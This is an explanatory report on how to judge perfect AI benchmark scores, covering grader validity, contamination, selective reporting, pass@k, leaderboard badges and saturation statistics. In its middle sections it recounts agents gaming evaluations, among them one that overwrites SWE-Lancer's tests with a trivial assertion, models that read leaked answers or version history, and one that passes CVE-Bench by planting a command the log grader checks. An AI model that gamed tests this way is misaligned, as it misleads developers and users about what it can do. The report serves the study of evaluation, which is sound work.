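# Perfect benchmark scores: how to tell real ability from a weak evaluation

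## What a perfect benchmark score claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of AI models use benchmarks to compare models, track progress and advertise new releases. They usually report the share of tasks passed, from 0 to 1 or from 0% to 100%. A perfect score suggests that the model has mastered whatever the benchmark is named after. That is sometimes true, but an easy test, careless marking, answers the model had already seen and cheating can all produce the same score.

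AIME 2025 is a typical case. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination is a contest for strong secondary-school students, and the benchmark consists of all 30 problems from the two 2025 papers. Every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *AIME 2025*, a page on a site that collects published scores, listed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro first with a score of 1.000. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), reports 100.0% for both the Pro and Thinking versions without tools. This score means that the grader compared the model's final number with the official answer to each problem and recorded a pass every time. OpenAI did not state how many times the model attempted each problem.

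In this report, a task is a single item with defined inputs and a criterion for success, and a trial is one attempt at a task. Both definitions come from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The grader is whatever decides if an answer passes, and a pass means only that the grader accepted the answer. The grader can be a text comparison, a suite of software tests, a check on the final state of a database, another model acting as judge, or a person.

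Graders sometimes accept wrong or missing work, which is a false pass, and sometimes reject correct work, which is a false fail. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives an example of a false pass from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Asked how long a route would take, an agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the grader marked it correct although the right answer was 63 minutes. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, the grader rejected a correct answer of 96.12 because it required 96.124991…. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. Its score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and also ran the model in a less restrictive setup.

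A self-reported score is published by the model's own developer, without an outside run. All 113 results that LLM Stats lists for AIME 2025 are self-reported, and none are marked as verified. Artificial Analysis, an outside company, runs the tests itself, and its *AIME 2025 Benchmark* gives GPT-5.2 99.0% at its highest reasoning setting. A single run over 30 problems can yield 96.7% or 100% but nothing in between, so 99.0% must be an average over several runs in which the model occasionally missed a problem.

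### From ability to verdict

An ability leads to a recorded pass in two steps. The solver uses the ability to do the task, and the grader recognises that the task is done. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets a condition for each step. The paper is about agents, which are models that use tools to do a job through a series of actions, but the conditions apply to any benchmark.

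Task validity is the condition that a task can be done if and only if the solver has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity is the condition that the grader passes an answer if and only if the task was done. With A for "has the ability", T for "did the task" and V for "the grader passed it":

- task validity: A ⇔ T
- outcome validity: T ⇔ V

Reading a perfect score as mastery means inferring from a pass (V) that the task was done (T), and from the completed task that the model has the ability (A). The parts of the two conditions that matter most are therefore "no pass without the task done" and "no task done without the ability". Failures in the opposite directions, where able solvers cannot finish a broken task or the grader rejects finished work, mainly explain scores that are too low. But they can also cast doubt on a perfect score. If a benchmark contains impossible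 tasks or wrong answer keys, an honest and fully competent solver cannot reach 1.0, so a model's score of 1.0 needs explaining.

Suppose a benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can read French contracts. Each question offers four clauses and asks which one contradicts a fifth, but the question writers accidentally made the correct clause the longest every time. A model that can't read French can answer every question correctly by picking the longest clause, and the grader is right to accept those answers. The benchmark lacks task validity because a model can do the task without being able to read French contracts.

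Suppose a task asks an agent to repair a program that calculates sales tax, and the grader runs the repaired program on one purchase of 100 euros. The agent writes a program that always returns the tax on 100 euros. It passes but is wrong for purchases of any other amount, so the evaluation lacks outcome validity. Anthropic likewise distinguishes what an agent reports from what it has done. A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

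Such failures are common in published benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks against a checklist and found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven. The two conditions are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, agents can pass some tasks by doing nothing. One can blame the task, because leaving an unchangeable ticket alone takes no skill, or the grader, because it checks only whether the database is unchanged. The paper lists the problem under both conditions. For someone judging a score, the label matters less than how easily an agent could pass.

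### Eight explanations for the same number

A perfect score has at least eight possible explanations. Two of them involve the grader and are easy to confuse. A lenient grader often passes wrong answers, while a mismatched grader checks something other than what the task asks for, so it can both pass wrong answers and fail right ones. We would expect to see different additional evidence under each explanation, so no single check can establish which is right.

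| Explanation | What else one would then observe |
|---|---|
| Mastery | The model does about as well on new tasks of the same kind, set and marked by someone else. |
| The test is too easy | Many models, including small and cheap ones, score near the top, and differences between them reappear on a harder test. |
| Lenient grader | Answers that are wrong on purpose also pass. |
| Mismatched grader | Experts who mark the same answers disagree with the grader, over its passes and its fails alike. |
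| Answers available during the run | The record of the run shows the model reaching the answer, and the score drops once that route is closed. |
| Answers memorised in training | The score drops on reworded problems and on problems written after the model's training. |
| Manipulation of the scoring | The record shows changes to the tests or the grader, and the same work fails under a clean copy. |
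| Selective reporting | The score drops when every task and every attempt counts. |

Most of the unflattering explanations have documented examples. KernelBench tests the ability to write fast programs for graphics processors. It checks the programs on random inputs, but its generator varied only the values in those inputs, never their shape or layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs judged correct by about 31 percentage points. KernelBench also at one time left the correct results in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them. Anthropic saw a similar leak in its internal tests, where Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by examining the version history left by earlier trials.

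Mismatch is subtler because the grader may work exactly as written. CVE-Bench tests attacks on web software. In one kind of attack, the intruder makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader checked the database log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its query, even if it never ran. Zhu and colleagues measured that this raised scores by 32.5%. A mismatch can also lower scores for correct behaviour. The evaluation organisation METR found that in some of its own tasks, the instructions were to reach a stated threshold but the grader required agents to exceed it. As Anthropic recounts, models that ignored the stated goal therefore scored better than models that followed it.

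An agent can get a perfect score by tampering with the tests. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the machine where the agent worked, but the password didn't prevent the agent from overwriting the contents. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace each test with the assertion that 1 equals 1 and score 100% without finishing any of the jobs.

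Omitting part of a benchmark need not be dishonest, and developers sometimes disclose it. OpenAI omitted 40 of SWE-Lancer's 237 problems because they did not run on its infrastructure, and dropped the airline part of a successor to τ-bench because of poor answer keys. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had solved every challenge it attempted on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, in all ten trials. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40. In the worst case, the model would have failed the other five and scored 87.5% on the full set. Readers can calculate this because Anthropic disclosed the omission.

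Details of the setup can rule out some of these explanations without further testing. On AIME 2025, GPT-5.2 had no tools, so it could hardly have looked up answers during the run or tampered with the grader. A blind guess has one chance in a thousand of matching a three-digit answer, so lenient grading is not a serious worry either, although a model can get the correct number from a pattern it spotted but never proved. The outside figure of 99.0% leaves little room for selective reporting. Memorisation is harder to rule out because the contest took place in February 2025, ten months before the model's release, and the problems had been public since then.

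Perfect scores on AIME 2025 are clearly due partly to the test being easy for current models. LLM Stats shows three models at 100.0%, an average of 79.0% across all 113 models, and 99.2% for a small NVIDIA model that costs six cents per million input tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists AIME 2025 under "Legacy Evaluations". Harder mathematics tests still separated models when GPT-5.2 came out. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 40.3% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, and 14.6% on the fourth. A model can still have mastered AIME problems, as often happens when a test is easy. A perfect score then shows that the model has at least the ability the test demands, but not how much more it has.

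### What the tasks stand for

A perfect score can mislead even when a benchmark has both task validity and outcome validity, if its tasks are a poor sample of what people take them to measure. Psychologists call the wider requirement construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it for benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon, such as "reasoning" or "safety".

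Contestants take the AIME without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could answer every problem correctly and still make mistakes on the same mathematics with larger numbers, which the benchmark would not detect. A perfect score therefore supports the claim that the model solves AIME problems, but showing that it is good at mathematics takes more evidence.

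Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models, selected from 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine expert reviewers coded the papers on what each set out to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what it concluded. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one of these areas. Only 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Of the papers that defined what they meant to measure, 47.8% used a contested definition. Only 16.0% of the 445 papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most of the papers could not tell a real difference between two models from noise.

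These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The reviewers recorded only what each paper reported, so a benchmark with no written justification may still be a good one. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including many of the tests in launch announcements. Its evidence is about habits in the field, and it supports the conclusion that readers can't assume someone has checked whether a published benchmark's tasks support its claim.

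### Where a perfect score is the aim

When a test covers a bounded skill fairly and its grader is sound, a competent solver should score 1.0, as an adult should on the multiplication tables up to ten. A perfect score on such a test is no reason for suspicion. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to be a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. They caution that contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in training data, has probably raised scores over time, and that some users treat the result as a measure of logical reasoning in general. A near-perfect score on fresh problems of that kind would be good evidence of ability in grade-school mathematics.

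Anthropic distinguishes capability tests from regression tests. Capability tests should start with a low pass rate, so that there is room for improvement. Regression tests check that an agent can still handle what it handled before, and they should pass at nearly 100%. Once an agent reliably passes a capability test, that test can move into the regression suite. A perfect score on it then no longer shows progress, but a drop is a sign that the agent may have gotten worse.

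Reliability is another aim that only a perfect score meets. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the leading model's score was 92.4% in early December 2026. The shortfall is less surprising given that small error rates add up under repetition. A model that answers an easy question correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 37% chance of answering it correctly a hundred times in a row.

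## Who produced the number, and under what conditions

The first check on a perfect score is to find out who ran the test and under what conditions. A developer that tests its own model gains from a high score, and it also decides how many attempts to allow, which tools to switch on and which run to publish. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how AI companies use coding scores to promote new models while their customers use the same scores to decide what to buy.

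A self-reported score need not be wrong. On AIME 2025, Artificial Analysis's outside run came within a point of OpenAI's own figure. But even honest testers can get very different results from the same model. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and published scores on it for LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, include both 63.7 and 48.8. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, a guide from a group that works on evaluation reporting, attributes gaps like this to differences in settings. Someone judging a score should therefore ask for eight things:

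| Ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks | A model that gets 97% of answers right has a 40% chance of a perfect score on 30 tasks, but only a 0.01% chance on 300. |
| Which subset | The omitted tasks may be the ones the model fails. |
| Version of the tasks and grader | Maintainers correct both over time, so two scores under one name may come from different tests. |
| Number of attempts | Crediting the best of several attempts raises the score. |
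| Tools and internet access | A model that can search the web may find the answers there. |
| Excluded runs | If 8 of 100 runs crash and the tester drops them, 92 passes become 100%. |
| Full transcripts | They show how the model got its passes. |
| Score of a simple baseline | If a program that does no real work also scores high, a pass means little. |

A missing detail, such as the number of attempts behind GPT-5.2's score on AIME 2025, means that readers can't rule out one of the unflattering explanations, but it doesn't prove cheating.

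### How five attempts turn 80% into 100%

The rule for counting attempts can produce a perfect score by itself. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a model has an 80% chance of passing each one on any attempt. With one attempt per task, the model averages 80 out of 100, and its chance of a perfect score is 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion.

Now suppose the tester credits a task if any of five independent attempts passes, a rule known as pass@5. The model misses a task only if it fails five times in a row:

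- chance of credit for one task: 1 − 0.2^5 = 0.9997
- chance of 100 out of 100: (1 − 0.2^5)^100 ≈ 0.97

If the tester instead requires all five attempts to pass, the chance of credit falls to 0.8^5, and the same model averages about 33 out of 100. Someone who sees only the final number can't tell which rule produced it.

The calculation assumes that the model's failures are random. If the model always passes 80 of the tasks and never passes the other 20, it scores 80 out of 100 with five attempts, the same as with one. Real models fall between these two cases, so the single-attempt score is worth asking for whenever a developer reports the best of several attempts.

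Counting the best attempt is reasonable when the user can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with a thorough test suite can generate five programs and keep the one that works. But someone who asks a medical question five times and gets three different answers has no answer key to check them against.

A developer can get a similar boost by repeating the whole test and publishing the best run. A model that solves each AIME problem 97% of the time has a 40% chance of a perfect score in a single run over 30 problems. Over five runs, the chance of at least one perfect score is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. The developer could then truthfully report a score of 100% with one attempt per problem.

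### Scores on Hugging Face model pages

Many people come across self-reported scores on the Hub, a website where the company Hugging Face hosts open models and datasets. Each model there can have a model card, a text file that describes it. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, authors can list their results in a structured block at the top of the file, and the site displays them in a box on the model's page. The company acknowledges in *Evaluate on the Hub* that such scores are "often created by the author, rather than by the community".

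Hugging Face announced Community Evals in its *Changelog* on February 5, 2026. Maintainers can register a benchmark with a file that specifies how to run the test, and the benchmark's page then gathers scores from model pages across the site into a leaderboard. Anyone can add a score to any model by opening a pull request, a proposed change that the model's owner can accept or reject. The site keeps a history, so readers can see who added or changed a score and when.

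Authors can still close these requests or hide results on their own models, as InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* reports. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the documentation for the new format, lists only three required fields: the benchmark, the task and the score. The dataset version and the source of the result are optional. There are no fields for the number of attempts or the use of tools, so an author can disclose them only in the free-text notes. A score of 1.0 can therefore meet the format's requirements with almost none of the information in the table above.

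Entries can carry four badges:

| Badge | Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | A valid digital token proves that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect, an open-source testing framework. | Whether the grader is sound, whether the model saw the answers in training, and how many other runs there were. |
| Community | Someone submitted the score in a pull request that is still open. | Whether anyone has checked the score. |
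| Leaderboard | The entry links to the benchmark's dataset. | Everything about how the tester got the score. |
| Source | The entry links to evaluation logs or an outside source. | Whether the logs are complete and support the score. |

The verified badge is the strongest of the four. It means the evaluation ran in a known environment, so others can repeat it. However, a grader that accepts wrong answers will accept them again in the repeat. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes the matching data field as showing whether a result "has been independently verified", but the badge doesn't guarantee that. Its condition covers only where the evaluation ran and with what software, so the developer may have started the run.

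"Verified" has other meanings too. In the older model-card format, it marked results from Hugging Face's own evaluation service, according to Hugging Face's *Repository Cards*. The EvalEval Coalition, which collects evaluation results from many sources, gives a verified checkmark to results that arrive through an organisation's official account. The coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* says the mark signals that the numbers "come straight from the source". A developer's score for its own model can earn that checkmark without anyone else running the test.

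The coalition's records contain much of what a Hugging Face entry lacks. Each one lists who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the metric means. It can also include the model's output on every task. The collection has about 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models. Contributors can post a score to Hugging Face with a source badge that links to the full record.

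In June 2024, most models on the Hugging Face Hub had no documented evaluation. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, a 2025 AI ethics conference paper by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, started from the Hub's 700,072 model repositories and identified 456,545 that were ready to use. The researchers scanned the model cards for sections on evaluation and on risks, ignoring template text such as "More information needed". Only 15.9% of the models documented any evaluation, and 2.2% discussed risks or limitations. Individuals contributed about 88% of the projects, so these figures mostly describe hobbyists and small teams rather than leading developers.

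Chakraborti and colleagues then asked if developers who evaluate their models are also more open about the risks. They took 7,092 open-source models of known size and training data, and adjusted for differences such as popularity, age and team size. Models with a documented evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of having documented risks. But among the 789 models that had competed on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, each increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds of documented risks. Fewer than 70 of the 789 had any documented risks, so this estimate is based on few cases. It doesn't prove that competition made developers less careful, but it suggests that a high score is no reason to assume thorough documentation.

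### Publishing the best of many

The best-studied case of selective disclosure comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors to the site put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The operators turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. The ratings have no maximum, so no model can get a perfect score, but developers can disclose only their best result, as they can on a fixed test.

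Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model in private and published a rating only for the version they chose to release. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43.

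Every rating contains some luck because it rests on a limited number of votes. If a developer tests N versions and keeps the highest rating, the expected result is higher than the expected rating of any one version:

E[max(R₁, …, R_N)] > E[R_k], for N ≥ 2 versions of equal expected strength

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

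LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but the paper's argument doesn't depend on a real difference between the copies, because a developer that can see both ratings can publish whichever is higher by chance.

The two sides also disagree on the size of the advantage. The operators criticised an early simulation that showed a gain of 100 points or more, because the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. The revised paper simulates individual contests and reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, although one of its summaries still gives 100 points from testing 10. LMArena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes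 come in. On Arena's scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of contests, and an 11-point lead about 52%.

Much of this gap comes from what each side simulated. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes submitting identical models, so one outscores the others only by luck, and fresh votes remove that advantage. Singh and colleagues assumed that the versions differ in how well they do on Arena, so picking the best one brings a lasting gain. LMArena thinks this helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers find the model that best suits Arena's voters, which may not be better at anything else. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on Arena.

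Meta also entered a different version of Llama 4 in Arena from the one it released to the public. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a statement in which Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison also found Arena's first reply to the paper disappointing because it did not address the incentive to enter dozens of versions and keep the best.

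Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, any model tested anonymously before release has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. LMArena had promised this only for developers that tested more than ten versions at once. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, and developers that offer a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that it is identical to the version they release. But they can still test several versions privately, with no stated limit, and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had called for Arena to publish every result and suggested a cap of three versions at a time. The new rules address ratings inflated by luck, but the public still can't see how many versions a developer tried.

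### Audit trails and their costs

Ganhotra proposes a general rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with a trail covering both the benchmark and the run. It would describe how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed, which unstated requirements the tests impose, what the maintainers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the developer would publish a second score for that part.

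His main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that OpenAI released in August 2024 as a more reliable test of coding ability. OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026 because of faulty tests and leaked answers, and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later, it found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken too. Meanwhile, companies had used the scores in launch announcements and sales presentations.

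Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but disclosed nothing about what the test contains or how it was vetted. Without those details, outsiders cannot answer most of the eight questions about such a score.

However, full disclosure may lead developers to train on the test, deliberately or not, because transcripts often contain the tasks and their solutions. An experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests how much this could help. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but increased the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a model as the judge, so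 the gain may not carry over to Arena itself. Even so, the experiment shows that training on material resembling a test can greatly raise the score on it.

Documentation also takes time and money, which is hardest for volunteers and small teams. When tests are kept secret, the public has to trust whoever runs them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators that hide some or all of their process, including companies such as Scale AI that curate their own private tests. One compromise is to keep the live tasks secret, let an independent auditor inspect them, and publish a sample or the retired tasks.

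The risk of leaks justifies withholding tasks and solutions, but not the conditions of a run. A developer can state the number of attempts, the tools it allowed and the runs it excluded without revealing any questions. The risk of leaks is also a weak reason for withholding audit results on tasks that are already public. OpenAI announced how many of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken but, as Ganhotra notes, did not publish the verdict on each task. Others therefore cannot use its audit to recalculate their own scores.

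## Whether the test has run out of room

An honest, well-documented run can still produce an uninformative score if the test is too easy for the models taking it. Scores then cluster at or near the maximum, which test designers call a ceiling effect. If everyone in a class spells "cat" correctly, the teacher hasn't learned who spells best. Similarly, a benchmark on which five models score 1.0 doesn't help anyone choose among them. The second check on a perfect score is therefore whether the test can still distinguish between strong models.

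### Why easy tasks carry little information

Item response theory, a branch of statistics that test designers developed for human exams, makes the ceiling effect precise. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains how it carries over to AI: each model is a respondent, each question is an item, and each response is correct or incorrect. In a common version, the two-parameter logistic model, the chance P that a model passes a task is:

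P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time.

Statisticians use a quantity called Fisher information to measure how much one answer reveals about ability. For this model, as *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes, the information from a single task is:

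I = a² P(1 − P)

It peaks at P = 0.5 and falls to zero as P approaches 1. Information from independent tasks adds up, so one can work out how many easy tasks it takes to replace a single task of the right difficulty. With a = 1:

| Chance of a pass | Information from one task | Tasks needed to match one task at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | about 3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | about 25 |
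| 99.9% | 0.001 | about 250 |
| 100% | 0 | no number is enough |

Suppose two models differ in ability by two units. On tasks whose difficulty lies halfway between them, they score about 27% and 73%. On much easier tasks, five units below the weaker model, they score 99.3% and 99.9%. On a test of 100 of these easier tasks, there is a 47% chance that both get a perfect score, which would hide the difference between them.

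The same arithmetic distorts how progress looks over time. If ability rises by one unit with each new release, the score might go from 73% to 88%, 95%, 98% and 99.3%. The gains shrink from 15 points to about 1 even though ability rises at a constant pace. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against reading such a slowdown in scores as a slowdown in AI, because scores can't exceed 100%.

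A test can run out of room even when its tasks are well written. On HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks models to pick the likeliest continuation of a short text, *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that higher discrimination added much more information when a task's difficulty was close to the model's ability than when it was far from it. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that a large share of benchmark tasks carried almost no information, especially about the weakest and strongest models. Part of this loss came from treating each task's estimated difficulty as exact, when a task that looks trivial may be harder than estimated. Averaging over the plausible difficulties largely avoided the problem. But no such correction can recover a difference between two models that both passed every task.

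A perfect score also puts no upper limit on the estimate of ability, θ. The higher θ is, the more likely a perfect score becomes, so the best-fitting value is infinite.

The two-parameter model assumes that a more capable model has a better chance of solving each task. In practice, one model may be better at geometry and another at algebra, and *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions* describes an extension that allows for this. The extension estimates these differences from the tasks each model fails, so it can't detect them between models that solve every task.

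### Saturation and stagnation

Researchers say a benchmark has saturated when it can no longer separate the top models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more precisely. The top models' scores must be statistically alike and close to the highest score the benchmark appears to allow.

If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. Five models might all be stuck at 40% because they share a weakness, and a new kind of model could spread the scores out again. Akhtar and Reuel's slides on the study, also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example. The definition doesn't depend on human performance, since models can all outscore people and still differ from one another.

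Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise one would expect in their scores. For a best score s₁ and a fifth-best score s₅ on n tasks:

1. Effective number of tasks: n_eff = n^0.5
2. Standard error of each score: SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n_eff)
3. Standard error of the difference: SE_Δ = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)
4. Gap relative to noise: R_norm = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ
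5. Saturation index: S = exp(−R_norm²)

S runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the gap is small relative to the noise. The researchers call values from 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or above very high.

Suppose the best model scores 1.00 on 500 tasks and the fifth-best scores 0.98. The effective number of tasks is √500, or about 22.4. The standard error of the top score is zero, because s(1 − s) is zero when s is 1. The standard error of the difference is therefore just that of the fifth score, √(0.98 × 0.02 / 22.4), or about 0.0296. R_norm is 0.02 / 0.0296, or about 0.68, and S is exp(−0.68²), or about 0.63, which means the benchmark is moderately saturated.

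MATH-500 is a real benchmark of the same size, made up of 500 competition problems. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on it, which gives an index of 0.92.

### What happens when all five models are perfect

If all five models score exactly 1.0, the gap and the standard error are both zero, so R_norm becomes 0/0. Akhtar and colleagues avoid this by adding a small number, ε, to the denominator. R_norm is then 0/ε = 0, whatever the size of ε, and S is exp(0) = 1, which means full saturation.

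The formula for the standard error gives zero for a perfect score, which implies that the score has no uncertainty, even on a test of ten tasks. But a model that passes all ten could easily fail an eleventh, and a proper confidence bound accounts for that.

### How much the formula's settings matter

The first step of the index uses the square root of the number of tasks, 22.4 instead of 500, whereas the ordinary standard error uses the full number. This makes the scores look much noisier than they are. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand. With the full count, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever appear saturated.

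The way the index accounts for test size can change a benchmark's saturation category. In the worked case, the index is 0.63 with the square root of the test size, about 0.00004 with the full count of 500, and 0.98 if test size is ignored. The same two scores therefore count as moderate, very low or very high saturation. When the researchers varied this setting across their 60 benchmarks, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.92 against the default. But only 23% and 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although most of the others moved only to a neighbouring one.

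So the index is better suited to comparing benchmarks than to deciding whether two models differ. In the worked case, the fifth-best model failed ten tasks that the best model passed, and passed none that the best model failed. If the two were equally able, this result would be as likely as ten coin flips all landing on the same side, which happens about once in 500 tries. An ordinary statistical test would show that the models differ, even though the benchmark is "moderately saturated".

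Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is a starker example. Its top five models spanned 11.4 points, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as substantial separation, with an index of 0.22. But the gap is only 1.23 of their enlarged standard errors, and they require 1.96 before they treat models as different. The same gap would be nearly nine ordinary standard errors.

### The study of 60 benchmarks

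Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards, and generally required each to appear in at least five reports. They added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of the resulting 60 benchmarks, including age, number of tasks, answer format and whether the test data were public.

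The index was high or very high for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high. In a regression that included the properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so.

The effect of test size is partly built into the index. If the best and fifth-best scores stay at 1.00 and 0.98 and only the number of tasks changes, the index changes with it:

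| Number of tasks | Effective number | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 22 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 71 | 0.24 |
| 50,000 | 224 | 0.01 |

The link is real, because larger tests measure small differences more precisely. But it would appear in the data even if test size had no effect on the models' scores.

The evidence that older benchmarks are more saturated is weaker than its place among the main findings suggests. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60, but the increase was not statistically significant before the researchers adjusted for other properties. They suspect that developers repeatedly tune models to the same fixed tests, but acknowledge that their analysis can't identify the cause. Older tests may instead be easier because their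 designers wrote them for weaker models.

Some popular safeguards were not associated with lower saturation. Benchmarks with private test data were about as saturated as public ones, and open-ended benchmarks were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age.

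The finding on private tests is based on only four benchmarks. If two of the four were saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%, so keeping a test private might still have a large benefit. The comparison of answer formats is more reliable because it covers 31 open-ended benchmarks and 28 closed ones of similar age, but it would still usually miss a true difference of 20 percentage points.

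Nobody assigned these properties at random, either. Designers who keep their data private may also write harder questions, and developers choose which results to publish. If models solved a benchmark within months, developers may have stopped reporting it before it had appeared in five of their reports. That would make young benchmarks look more durable than they are.

Keeping test data private also makes it harder for a model to memorise the answers, a benefit the index doesn't measure. A perfect score on a private test is therefore stronger evidence of ability than the same score on a public one. This is true even if both tests saturate equally fast, because a private test can still saturate when models become good at its tasks.

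### Saturation with and without mastery

The index measures how far a test has lost its ability to tell models apart, not whether the models did the tasks. Five models get an index of 1 if they all solve every problem, if they all score 20%, or if they all fail half the problems but the grader accepts any answer. The formula uses only the expected noise and the gap between scores, so it omits the second condition in the researchers' definition, that scores are close to the ceiling.

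LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, had an index of 0.99 when its top models scored about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation, so at least one of the 29 benchmarks with high or very high values had not saturated by their definition. Readers need the scores themselves to tell stagnation from saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "a neutral, not a negative phenomenon". If a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, scores converging near the top may mean that models have mastered the task. But in their slides, Akhtar and Reuel call saturation on benchmarks with known validity problems "the worst case", because it creates false confidence that a question about capability is settled.

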